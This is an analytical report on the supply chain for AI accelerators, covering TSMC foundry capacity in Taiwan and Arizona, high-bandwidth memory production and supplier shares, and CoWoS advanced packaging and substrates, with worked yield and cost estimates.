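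Tesla chose to have both TSMC and Samsung make its AI5 chip. Samsung finished its version of the design in July 2026 (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*).

Moving a design between related processes at one foundry is much easier. TSMC's A13, due in 2029, is a slightly shrunken version of A14 with compatible design rules, so customers can reuse much of their A14 design work.

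A second version probably takes a year or more, including the time in the fab. A company that sells tens of billions of dollars' worth of accelerators a year can afford the cost. The harder problems are finding enough engineers and accepting a chip that may be slower or arrive later than its rivals. Wei told analysts that choosing a foundry's technology, testing it and reaching volume production takes about five years.

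Some customers also fear losing their place in TSMC's queue. *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes an unnamed executive as saying that if a complete switch to Rapidus failed, "we couldn't go back to TSMC." Splitting production between two foundries reduces that risk, but the designer must pay for two versions of the chip.

### Taiwan and Arizona

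According to Akimitsu, about 92 percent of leading-edge fabrication takes place in Taiwan. TSMC's main project elsewhere is in Phoenix, Arizona, where its planned investment has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. The plan covers 12 fabs and packaging plants. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) and People News' *川普盛讚魏哲家「大人物」 台積電2650億美元布局曝最新進度* give their status in early December 2026.

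| Plant | Process | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | N4 | Volume production since late 2024 |
| Second fab | N3 | Building complete, tools going in, volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | N2 and A16 | Under construction since 2025, production due by the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | N2 and A16 | Early construction |
| First packaging plant | Packaging | Early construction |
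| Fifth fab | Not announced | Ground broken on 4 December 2026 |

The first fab's yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026) reported that Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the fab in 2026 and that AMD has shipped millions of server processors made there. These counts aren't enough to determine how many wafers the fab produces, because a wafer can hold hundreds of small phone chips but only about 60 of the largest accelerator dies.

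TSMC has made Blackwell dies for Nvidia in Arizona since October 2025. But it has no packaging plant there yet, so the dies go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging. Until that changes, a shutdown in Taiwan would leave the Arizona dies unpackaged too.

New processes also reach Arizona late. TSMC began volume production of N3 in Taiwan at the end of 2022, almost five years before the planned start in Phoenix. Arizona's N3 line will be the company's first outside Taiwan, and a fab in Japan is due to follow in 2028.

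Taiwan's share of leading-edge chip output, now 92 percent, will probably fall, but slowly. Hardwareluxx reports that TSMC has 20 fabs under construction, 13 of them (65 percent) in Taiwan. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the new plants differ in size and some will make older kinds of chips.

### Why capacity grows slowly

According to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026), Wei announced in April 2026 that TSMC would expand N3 capacity, breaking with its policy of not adding capacity to a process once it had reached a target level.

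TSMC had been cautious because three designers who each expect to win half of a market will together forecast 150 percent of it. Wei said in July that each customer tells him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth." TSMC now checks the progress of its customers' data centres to make sure its chips will not end up in storage.

An underused fab is also very expensive. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion, written off over five years, and can make 480,000 wafers a year. Each wafer then carries $8,300 of the cost if the fab is full, and $16,700 if it is half empty. TSMC would bear the cost of unused capacity itself, but if it builds too little, much of the harm falls on customers, who have few other suppliers and will mostly wait.

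If its rivals were stronger, TSMC would be more likely to lose customers who are waiting for capacity, and the company seems to see that risk. In October Wei said that he did not intend to leave business to others, as UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期* reported. TSMC had also raised its 2026 budget from the range of $52 billion to $56 billion that it announced in January, though part of the increase pays for more expensive tools. Even so, Wei called the gap between demand and supply "very big" in July and declined to quantify it.

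A new fab starts producing chips years after the decision to build it. Construction takes two or three years, and then the foundry has to tune the process and customers have to test their designs on the new line before they rely on it. TSMC finished the building for its second Arizona fab in 2025 but will not reach volume production until the third quarter of 2027. For a new process such as A14, Wei puts the time from development to high volume at five to seven years.

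Converting existing lines is quicker than building new fabs. TSMC is moving N5 tools to N3 production in Taiwan and trying to get more wafers out of every fab. However, conversion reduces the N5-family capacity that Blackwell and Trainium2 still need. Fabs that break ground now will add little before 2029, so until then the supply of processor dies depends mostly on conversions, better yields and fabs already under construction.

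## High-bandwidth memory

A processor die has room for only a small fraction of the memory a large AI model needs, so the model's data sits in separate memory chips. The processor has to wait whenever these chips deliver data too slowly.

When a chatbot writes an answer, the processor produces one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token it reads the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and a stored record of the conversation so far. The shortest possible time for one such pass is

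t = M / B

where M is the amount of data and B is the memory's bandwidth, the amount it delivers per second. Nvidia's H100 has a bandwidth of about 3 terabytes a second. If the weights take up 60 gigabytes, each pass takes at least 20 milliseconds, however fast the processor is. With one ordinary DDR5 memory module, which delivers about 51 gigabytes a second, it would take 1.2 seconds. An operator can serve many users in the same pass so that they share one reading of the weights, but each conversation still has its own record to read. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, conclude that bandwidth limits most of this work more than arithmetic does. All the leading accelerators use HBM.

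HBM gets its bandwidth mainly from having many wires. With n data wires that each carry f gigabits a second, the bandwidth in gigabytes a second is n × f / 8. A DDR5 module has 64 data wires, and a stack of HBM3E, the generation before the current one, has 1,024. At 9.6 gigabits a second per wire, one stack delivers 1.2 terabytes a second. With this many wires, each one has to be very short, so the memory must sit right beside the processor. Only two of the processor's four edges are free for it, because the other two carry data in and out of the package. Memory makers therefore stack memory chips vertically to fit more into the limited space.

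HBM bandwidth is still falling behind processor speed. Processor speed triples about every two years while bandwidth only doubles, according to a talk by Micron's Raghu Sreeramaneni that the newsletter Fireside Alpha summarised.

### How a stack is made

The memory maker starts with a wafer of DRAM dies. Etching tools cut narrow holes into the silicon, and deposition and plating tools fill them with copper. These vertical connections, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), carry power and data between the layers of the finished stack. The maker then fixes the wafer to a temporary carrier and grinds down its back until the copper shows, which leaves the dies 30 to 50 micrometres thick. It also adds tiny solder bumps to both sides. The top die needs no TSVs and stays thicker so that it survives later handling.

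After testing, a machine called a bonder stacks the good dies on a base die, which manages the stack and exchanges data with the processor. Samsung and Micron put a film between the dies, then press and heat each layer as they add it. SK hynix melts the solder in the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a liquid compound, a method called mass reflow with moulded underfill. Patel and colleagues consider this method faster and better at carrying heat away. Heat also matters after delivery, since they report that HBM faults are the leading cause of accelerator failures in data centres.

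### What changed with HBM4

HBM4 went into volume production in 2026, mainly for Nvidia's Rubin accelerators. It doubles the number of data wires per stack to 2,048. Samsung's version runs at 11.7 gigabits per second per wire, so each stack delivers about 3 terabytes per second, roughly the total memory bandwidth of an H100.

Many engineers expected HBM4 to need hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper without solder bumps and so makes room for more layers. But it requires extremely clean surfaces and makes the dies harder to test before stacking. The standards body JEDEC removed the immediate need by raising the maximum stack height from 720 to 775 micrometres, enough for 16 layers with bumps. Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* forecasts mass adoption of hybrid bonding with HBM5, around the end of the decade.

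Memory makers used to build the base die with their own DRAM processes, but the HBM4 base die performs more functions, and two of the three suppliers now use a foundry process for it.

| Supplier | DRAM process in first HBM4 | Maker of the base die |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 1b | TSMC, 12 nm |
| Samsung | 1c, one generation newer | Samsung's own foundry, 4 nm |
| Micron | 1b | Micron |

Introl's *South Korea's HBM4 Moment* gives the process for SK hynix's base die, and 박 (2026), *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*, gives the DRAM processes and the process for Samsung's base die. SK hynix now depends on TSMC for the base die in every HBM4 stack, but these dies use an older process and don't compete with the newest accelerators for capacity. Samsung's base dies come from 4-nanometre lines that are already full through 2027.

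AMD and Nvidia plan to move some of their processors' functions into custom base dies. This would probably make HBM less interchangeable, because a memory maker could not sell one designer a stack built for another.

### Stacking yield

One bad joint can ruin a whole stack, including all the good dies in it. If each layer succeeds with probability y, the share of stacks with n layers that work is

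Y = yⁿ

| Success per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |

The formula treats each layer as independent. In practice, small tilts that are harmless in one layer can add up, so tall stacks do somewhat worse than the table suggests.

Total losses are larger because some dies fail before stacking. SK hynix's cumulative yield for HBM4, which covers every step from the bare wafer to the final test, recently reached the mid-60 percent range, according to 조 in *SK하이닉스 HBM4 수율 60%대 향상…삼성 추격에 생산 효율 높인다*. If stacking yielded 89 percent, the other steps together would have to yield about 73 percent to give 65 percent overall. This is consistent with the view of Patel and colleagues that most of the difficulty is in making the dies. Raising the cumulative yield from 60 to 65 percent produces 8.3 percent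 more stacks from the same equipment.

Manufacturers can also get more stacks from the same supply of DRAM by using fewer layers in each. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* that the two companies aim to start shipping eight-layer HBM4 to Nvidia in the second quarter of 2027, while Nvidia reconsiders the memory for its Rubin Ultra accelerators. An eight-layer stack can have the same bandwidth as a 12-layer one but only two-thirds of the capacity. At a 99 percent yield per layer, the same number of DRAM dies would make 56 percent more working stacks. If DRAM limits production, Nvidia could ship more accelerators by putting less memory in each.

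### Wafer area and the price of all memory

A bit of HBM takes up more of a wafer than a bit of ordinary DRAM, partly because the TSVs and the wide interface need space on every die. Patel and colleagues compare two SK hynix products. Its DDR4 stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, while its HBM3 stores 0.16, so each bit of HBM3 needs 1.85 times the area. The extra losses in manufacturing add to this:

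area ratio = (density of ordinary DRAM / density of HBM) × (yield of ordinary DRAM / yield of HBM)

If ordinary DRAM yields 90 percent and HBM yields 65 percent, the ratio is 1.85 × 1.38, or about 2.6. If HBM yields 55 percent, the ratio is 3.0. The 90 percent is an assumption and the densities come from older products, but the result is close to SemiAnalysis's estimate of about three, cited in The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. SemiAnalysis expects the ratio to approach four with HBM4. Samsung has told investors that the dies for the next two generations will be even larger.

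HBM and ordinary DRAM come from the same factories, so making more of one means making less of the other. If a company running 80 wafers of ordinary DRAM and 20 of HBM switches 10 from ordinary DRAM to HBM, its HBM output rises by half and its ordinary DRAM output falls by an eighth. Its total output in bits falls by 8 percent, because an HBM wafer yields fewer bits. Phone and computer makers then have to compete for a smaller supply of ordinary DRAM.

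Rising prices for ordinary DRAM can make HBM the less profitable product. A wafer of HBM earns more than a wafer of ordinary DRAM only if HBM sells for more than three times as much per bit, and stacking costs raise that threshold. If HBM sells for five times as much and the price of ordinary DRAM then quadruples while HBM's price stays the same, HBM sells for only 1.25 times as much, and a manufacturer would earn more by making ordinary DRAM.

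In the third quarter of 2026, worldwide DRAM revenue was 369 percent higher than a year earlier on only about 4 percent more bits, so the average price was about 4.5 times as high. These figures come from the market tracker Counterpoint, as reported by 조 in *D램 시장 1년 새 5배 성장…삼성전자 1위 수성*. HBM revenue nearly doubled, but revenue from DDR memory grew sixfold. In the second quarter, HBM prices had fallen from a year earlier because HBM3E was getting cheaper and HBM4 was late, according to the Korean newspaper 헤럴드경제.

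HBM's use of wafers is only one cause of the price rise. AI servers also need a lot of ordinary DRAM for their general-purpose processors. Counterpoint found that data centres now have one of these processors for every two GPUs, up from one for every four, and each processor in Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems uses about 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, three times as much as in the previous generation.

HBM prices now seem to be catching up. TrendForce expects fourth-quarter contract prices to rise 10 to 15 percent for ordinary DRAM and 15 to 20 percent for all DRAM including HBM (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*). The combined figure is higher either because HBM prices are rising faster or because expensive HBM4 makes up more of the sales.

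Samsung's chip division made a record profit in the third quarter, while its phone and network businesses lost 0.6 trillion won (about $450 million). Mathur (2026), in *Samsung sees AI memory demand outstripping supply, raising cost concerns*, attributes the loss to cost pressures. Weaker phone sales free some of TSMC's N3 wafers for accelerators, but the additional accelerators require more HBM.

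### Supplier shares

Outside China, only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. The table gives Counterpoint's estimates of their shares of HBM revenue. Micron's 2025 share is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

| Quarter | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% | 4,762 |
| First quarter 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% | 4,246 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% | 3,913 |

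The latest index is about 3,900, equivalent to 2.6 equal-sized firms. That is 6 percent below the 4,174, or 2.4 firms, that Akimitsu calculated from 2025 shares. With three firms, the index cannot fall below 3,333, so the market would remain well above the 1,800 threshold even if their shares were equal. The market is more concentrated by country, because the two South Korean companies have over 80 percent of revenue, which implies a country-level index of at least 6,400.

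Samsung may have overtaken SK hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter. The research firm Bernstein put Samsung's at $8.7 billion, up 33 percent from the previous quarter, and SK hynix's at $7.6 billion, up 11 percent (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Bernstein based these estimates on South Korea's regional export statistics. It counted exports from South Chungcheong, where Samsung packages its HBM, as Samsung's, and exports from North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi as SK hynix's.

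The result depends heavily on the second-quarter figures used as the starting point. Bernstein's growth rates imply that the two companies were almost level that quarter, at $6.5 billion and $6.8 billion, whereas Counterpoint's estimates put SK hynix at one and a half times Samsung's size. Applying Bernstein's growth rates to Counterpoint's shares would leave SK hynix about 26 percent ahead in the third quarter. Export dates can also differ from the dates when companies record sales, and SK hynix's exports nearly doubled in September alone.

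Samsung's own account suggests a narrower gap with SK hynix, but not clearly a lead. 권 (2026) reports in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상* that Samsung told investors in October its share of HBM had risen to match its share of all DRAM. TrendForce puts Samsung's DRAM share at 37.8 percent. If Samsung had the same share of HBM, SK hynix would still be ahead unless Micron had more than 24 percent. Counterpoint expects Samsung to take first place in 2027.

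### Customer qualification

Nvidia tests a memory maker's HBM before buying it, even if the stack meets the JEDEC standard. It tests samples for speed, heat, power use and reliability, including how they behave once joined to its processor. If a sample fails, the supplier changes the design, makes new dies and submits again. The testing is repeated for every generation.

A customer can also change the requirements during development. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia raised the speed it wanted from HBM4 to more than 11 gigabits per second per wire, and all three suppliers had to revise their designs and send new samples, according to 聯合新聞網's *兩因素影響 TrendForce：預估HBM4量產時程延至第1季底*. Samsung began commercial shipments in February 2026.

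SK hynix, the market leader, took longer. TrendForce reported in June that the company was having trouble with the timing of HBM4's data signals, which delayed qualification and pushed full production into the third quarter. SK hynix moved some of the idle capacity to ordinary server and low-power DRAM. Wang (2026) reported in *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp* that it started volume shipments of 12-layer HBM4 to Nvidia at the end of June. Yet 김 reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had said on 5 June that all three suppliers were qualified and in production. Both accounts could be true if SK hynix had qualified at one speed and was still working on a faster version, but neither source confirms this.

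Because ordinary DRAM was selling at record prices, switching to it made the delay much cheaper for SK hynix than for its customers. It also makes the company's motives hard to judge. In October, suppliers told Korean media that SK hynix had postponed some orders for HBM4 stacking and testing equipment until 2027. 张, in *SK海力士HBM4后道设备订单推迟至明年，扩产节奏低于预期*, suggests technical trouble or a preference for ordinary DRAM as possible explanations, but notes that nobody has shown a link to technical faults. TecnoAndroid's *SK hynix HBM4, ordini rinviati al 2027* repeats unconfirmed claims that the liquid underfill does not flow evenly through HBM4's narrower gaps. SK hynix denies any change of plan. Its mid-60s yield, which it says is above target, counts against the most serious of these claims, but that figure also comes from the company's side.

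SK hynix had similar trouble around 2017. It struggled to pass customers' quality tests for HBM2 because it had adopted ambitious technology that proved hard to perfect, and Samsung captured most of the market's growth, according to *How HBM split the paths of Samsung, AMD and SK hynix*.

### Bonders and other specialised tools

A line that makes ordinary DRAM needs extra equipment before it can make HBM. Patel and colleagues identify the tools for making TSVs as the main bottleneck in this conversion. The line also needs plating tools, nearly all of which come from Applied Materials and Lam Research. Camtek and Onto sell optical machines that check the solder bumps. SK hynix developed its proprietary underfill with the Japanese company Namics, so it cannot simply buy the same material elsewhere.

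The most concentrated of these markets is the one for bonders, which must place each die to within a few micrometres or less. Hanmi, a South Korean company, committed early to machines for HBM while larger rivals ignored them, and by 2025 it had a near monopoly. It was SK hynix's only bonder supplier until the autumn of 2024, when SK hynix placed a large order with Hanwha, another Korean company, reportedly at a higher price.

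In April 2025 Hanmi responded by withdrawing its service engineers from SK hynix's factories. Patel and colleagues judged that without the engineers, SK hynix would have had to stop shipping its main HBM products within months, if not weeks. Hanwha had not yet delivered its machines, and bonders from a third company, ASMPT, did not work for SK hynix's 12-layer HBM3E. SK hynix placed a small order with Hanmi, and the engineers came back. SK hynix was then the world's largest HBM maker, with more than 60 percent of the market, but it depended on a much smaller company for maintenance. ASMPT, Besi and others have since been improving their bonders, which should weaken Hanmi's position.

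### Are three suppliers safer than one?

SK hynix's delay in 2026 is the best evidence that having several suppliers helps. Samsung had a qualified product, and its share rose by 12 percentage points in one quarter. Nvidia would have had to wait if it had relied on SK hynix alone.

A larger loss would be much harder to replace because none of the three has capacity to spare. SK hynix says customers have asked for more than twice as much HBM as it can supply, and that its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars*. Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027. Based on SK hynix's second-quarter share of revenue, a disaster that stopped its production would remove about half the world's supply. If Samsung and Micron could each raise output by 10 percent, they would replace only a tenth of the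 loss.

In an emergency, Samsung and Micron could move wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, an option that ASML and TSMC's packaging plants do not have. The two memory makers would first need more TSV tools and bonders, and high-end packaging tools already take over 18 months to arrive. They would also have to persuade buyers of ordinary memory to release them from long-term contracts.

A war or an export ban in South Korea could cut off the two largest HBM suppliers at once. All three suppliers also have an incentive to make less HBM when ordinary DRAM is more profitable. SK hynix, for instance, is expected to use its first new production space at Yongin for ordinary DRAM.

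Counterpoint does not expect the industry's large new factories to start running until 2028, but some new HBM capacity will arrive sooner. SK hynix plans to bring its M15X factory in Cheongju to full capacity by the end of 2026. Micron expects a packaging plant in Singapore to add to its HBM output from the first half of 2027, and a new factory in Taiwan to start shipping memory in mid-2027. SK hynix (2026) forecasts that demand for memory will exceed supply through 2030. The company benefits if customers believe this, because the prospect of a long shortage encourages them to sign contracts early.

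## Advanced packaging and substrates

CoWoS joins processor dies and HBM in two stages. The chips first go onto a wafer of interposers, and the modules cut from that wafer then go onto substrates.

### How CoWoS joins the parts

In the original version, CoWoS-S, the interposer is a thin piece of silicon that contains wiring but no processor circuits.

1. TSMC makes copper through-silicon vias in a blank silicon wafer, as memory makers do in DRAM, and builds several layers of fine wiring on top.
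2. A machine places tested processor dies and HBM stacks face down on each interposer, where tiny solder bumps line up with the wiring.
3. Heat melts the solder. A liquid resin, the underfill, fills the gaps between the bumps, and a moulding compound surrounds the chips.
4. TSMC grinds down the back of the wafer until the copper shows, adds larger solder bumps and cuts the wafer into modules.
5. TSMC or a partner solders each module to a substrate, fills the gap beneath it and attaches a metal lid or stiffening frame.

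An interposer's wiring is much coarser than a processor's, so TSMC can print it without EUV machines. The difficulty is that a large interposer exceeds the area a lithography machine can print at once, so TSMC has to print it in several exposures and join the wires where they meet, a technique called stitching. Each processor also needs its own interposer design, according to Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US*, because the layout depends on the size and position of every die and stack.

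TSMC offers two other versions that use less silicon.

| Version | Connecting layer | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS-S | One large piece of silicon | Fine wiring everywhere | Large pieces are expensive and fragile |
| CoWoS-R | Organic film with copper wiring | Lower cost | Coarser wiring |
| CoWoS-L | Organic film with small silicon bridges between chips | Larger packages, with fine wiring where chips meet | More parts to align |

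Nvidia's H100 uses CoWoS-S, and Blackwell uses CoWoS-L. The market tracker DIGITIMES expects CoWoS-L to account for 54.6 percent of the 26 million high-end cloud accelerators shipped in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*.

### Why larger packages mean fewer per wafer

Packagers measure interposer area in reticles. One reticle is 858 square millimetres, the area of a single lithography exposure. TSMC now mass-produces 5.5-reticle packages and plans 9.5-reticle packages for 2027 and 14-reticle packages for 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*.

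A square interposer with the area of 5.5 reticles covers 4,719 mm² and has sides of 68.7 mm. Nine fit on a 300 mm wafer, because the corners of a three-by-three block are 146 mm from the centre, just inside the wafer's 150 mm radius. A square interposer of 9.5 reticles covers 8,151 mm² and has sides of 90.3 mm, and only five fit, arranged like a plus sign. Each package therefore has 73 percent more interposer area, but the wafer yields 44 percent fewer interposers. At 14 reticles, no more than three square interposers fit.

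A plant that processes 130,000 wafers a month could therefore make 1.17 million of the smaller packages or 650,000 of the larger ones, before losses. It would need 80 percent more wafers to make as many large packages as small ones. Each large package does more computing, so total computing capacity falls by less than the number of accelerators.

Much of a round wafer is wasted at these sizes, since the nine 5.5-reticle squares that fit on it cover only 60 percent of its area. TSMC is developing a successor, CoPoS, that uses rectangular panels. A 310 mm square panel would have 36 percent more area than a wafer but would hold about 80 percent more interposers, either 16 of the smaller ones or nine of the larger ones. World Journal reports plans for trial production in mid-2027 and volume production at the end of 2028. MForum.ru's *TSMC* (2026) notes that large panels tend to warp and are hard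 to process evenly.

### The cost of a late failure

By the time a packager finds a bad joint, the resin has usually fixed all the chips in place and nobody can recover them economically. If the dies cost D, the memory H and the packaging P, and a share Y of packages work, then

cost per working package = (D + H + P) / Y

If the dies cost $800, the memory $3,000 and the packaging $1,000, failures add $98 to the cost of each working package at a yield of 98 percent, and $533 at 90 percent. The die and memory costs are invented, and the packaging cost is the top of MForum.ru's range of $900 to $1,000 for CoWoS. A failed package also wastes HBM that could have gone into another accelerator, which matters more than the money when memory is sold out.

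Testing the parts beforehand prevents many of these losses, but not those caused by joining. Chips and boards expand by different amounts when heated, and the resulting stress can crack a bump or bend the package.

TSMC reports yields above 98 percent for its 5.5-reticle packages (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*). If such a package has two processor dies and 12 HBM stacks, each part must join successfully an average of 99.86 percent of the time. The 14-reticle package planned for 2028 will have 20 computing units and 20 HBM stacks. At the same success rate per part, its yield would be 94 percent, and each failure would destroy more silicon.

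### How TSMC came to dominate

TSMC introduced CoWoS in the early 2010s. The main customer for it then was Xilinx, a maker of reprogrammable chips, and few other companies wanted to pay for it. Other firms could do this kind of work too. The Taiwanese foundry UMC made the interposer for AMD's first graphics processor with HBM, released in 2015, and ASE assembled the package. But Nvidia chose CoWoS for its P100 data-centre processor in 2016 and kept using it. When AI demand surged in 2023, TSMC had years of production experience with CoWoS, and most accelerator designers had already built their products around it.

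TSMC also makes nearly all the processor dies. A designer who has TSMC both make and package the dies avoids a dispute over whether the foundry or the packager caused a failure. Interposers are made with the kind of tools a foundry already owns, whereas traditional packaging companies had less experience with those tools and less money to invest.

Advanced packaging is now a valuable business. TrendForce cites a price of about $10,000 for a CoWoS wafer, comparable to a 7-nanometre processor wafer, although packaging requires cheaper equipment. In October 2026 the Taiwanese press reported that TSMC was considering raising prices by 10 to 20 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?*. TSMC has not confirmed the report. The increase would add at most $200 to a $1,000 package, a small amount compared with the tens of thousands of dollars an accelerator sells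 for.

TSMC's share, which Akimitsu estimates at 90 percent, may already be falling. DIGITIMES expects TSMC to package 85.8 percent of high-end cloud accelerators in 2027. That share alone would still put the concentration index above 7,300.

### Capacity since 2023

The table's figures for 2023 to 2025 are the estimates Epoch AI uses, and the later ones are forecasts from analysts and the press.

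| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | about 130,000 |
| 2027 | 180,000–200,000 |
| 2028 | 220,000–260,000 |

Using the midpoint of each range, capacity grew almost fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025. TSMC's own forecast from May 2026 is less precise but also shows rapid growth, at more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce.

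Comptoir Hardware's *TSMC veut augmenter ses tarifs* (2026) gives two monthly figures for TSMC's CoWoS packaging in 2026. The higher one, more than 130,000 wafers, comes from Taiwan's Commercial Times and is a rate for the end of the year, according to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*. The lower one, about 106,000, is the monthly average of the 1.275 million wafers that Goldman Sachs forecast for the whole year.

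If capacity rose steadily from 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 130,000 at the end of 2026, the average for 2026 would be 100,000, only 6 percent below Goldman's. The figures for 2025 are also close. 许's *高盛上调台积电2028年资本开支至980亿美元，AI扩产周期拉长到2032年后* reports Goldman's total for that year as 675,000 wafers, or 56,000 a month, and the average of Epoch AI's year-end figures is 54,000. UDN reports that Goldman's forecast also includes WMCM, a related TSMC process. This could account for some of the remaining difference.

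Forecasts for 2027 differ substantially. Goldman expects 2.73 million wafers, an average of 227,500 a month. *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估* (聯合新聞網) cites an investment adviser who expects only 180,000 a month even at the end of the year, and *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites market talk of 200,000 or more. An average cannot exceed the year-end rate while capacity is rising, so either Goldman counts a lot of WMCM or it is more optimistic than the other sources.

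TSMC could not meet demand in 2026 despite this growth. In July, Wei told analysts that packaging was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth", according to TSMC's transcript. In June, investors cited by TrendForce expected the shortfall to narrow from about 20 percent to 10 percent by the end of 2026. By September, Counterpoint expected the shortfall to stay near 20 percent in 2026 and not fall to about 10 percent until 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC Taps GlobalFoundries In $2B AI Chip Deal*.

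### What ASE, Amkor and Intel can take over

ASE of Taiwan, its subsidiary SPIL and the American company Amkor are the main outside packagers. They can take over one step of CoWoS or package whole products with their own processes.

Mounting modules on substrates was the easier step to outsource. In November 2024, ZDNet Korea's *TSMC, 내년 반도체 CoWoS 패키징 가격 인상…엔비디아, 수긍* reported that ASE was expected to handle 40 to 50 percent of this work for CoWoS-S in 2025. TSMC outsourced more of the CoWoS process in 2026, according to World Journal.

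Outside packagers do much less complete packaging than TSMC. DIGITIMES expects demand for CoWoS-like work at ASE, SPIL and Amkor to reach 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times the 2026 level. That implies about 85,000 wafers in 2026, or 7 percent of the 1.2 million that Goldman expects TSMC to ship. TrendForce's June report puts outside packagers' new capacity at 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, which would be far more than 85,000 a year. The TrendForce figure may include plants that handle only the substrate step, and capacity that opened too late in the year to produce much.

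Most of the complete packages are not accelerators. ASE's three main projects are Nvidia's Vera and AMD's Venice, both server processors, and a set of Broadcom networking chips. Moving any of these products out of TSMC frees CoWoS capacity for accelerators, so the outside packagers still help raise accelerator output. DIGITIMES expects ASE and SPIL to reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, and Amkor 20,000.

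Intel offers a different process, EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge). It places small silicon bridges inside the substrate, so it needs no interposer. MForum.ru puts the cost at up to a few hundred dollars per chip. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges.

Intel could offer little packaging for accelerators in 2026. DIGITIMES expects Amazon to use EMIB for some Trainium3 chips in the first half of 2027, and Google to use EMIB-T for its ninth-generation TPU in the first half of 2028. Taiwanese analysts cited by TecnoAndroid estimate that EMIB-T's capacity will equal 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. Wei told analysts that he welcomed EMIB-T because every die that Intel packages can still come from a TSMC wafer. His view is plausible because TSMC earns most of its revenue from wafers, but it might change if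 Intel used packaging to win orders for its own foundry.

### The GlobalFoundries contract

In October 2026 the American foundry GlobalFoundries agreed to make CoWoS-S interposers for TSMC in Malta, New York. The five-year contract is worth $2 billion, and volume production is due to start ramping up in the first half of 2028. GlobalFoundries has not disclosed prices or volumes, according to The Vanguard USA's *GlobalFoundries lands $2B TSMC interposer deal in New York*.

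The contract is worth an average of $400 million a year. TSMC is unlikely to pay more for an interposer wafer than the $10,000 it charges for the whole packaging job, so the contract should cover at least 40,000 wafers a year. That is about 1 percent of the 3.48 million CoWoS wafers that Goldman forecasts for 2028. At a hypothetical price of $2,000 per interposer wafer, the share would be about 6 percent.

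The agreement covers only the first step. Someone still has to attach the chips, fill and mould the gaps, and mount the modules. Amkor's Arizona plant for this work is not expected to open until 2028, and TSMC's not until 2029. GlobalFoundries also has not yet shown that it can stitch the largest interposers.

### Substrates

The substrate delivers power and spreads the interposer's closely spaced connections out to match the wider spacing on a server's circuit board. Manufacturers build it by adding layers of insulating film to both sides of a stiff core of glass cloth and resin. A laser drills tiny holes in each layer, and copper plating fills the holes and forms the wiring.

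Larger packages need much larger substrates. The 9.5-reticle package is expected to need one measuring 120 by 150 mm. Manufacturers process many substrates together on a panel, commonly about 510 by 515 mm, which holds 64 substrates of 60 by 60 mm but only 12 of the larger size. If the larger substrate also needs 12 layers per side instead of eight, each panel takes about 50% longer to layer. The same production line then makes only about an eighth as many substrates, before counting the extra defects.

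Ibiden of Japan has supplied most of the substrates for Nvidia's recent accelerators. Unimicron and Kinsus of Taiwan belong to TSMC's packaging alliance, and Shinko, Nan Ya and AT&S also make advanced substrates. By rough industry estimates, none of these companies has much more than a quarter of the market for substrates that use the insulating film. Customers still have to qualify each supplier for each product, but substrates are a weaker chokepoint than packaging. The supply of the materials inside them is much more concentrated.

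### Insulating film and glass cloth

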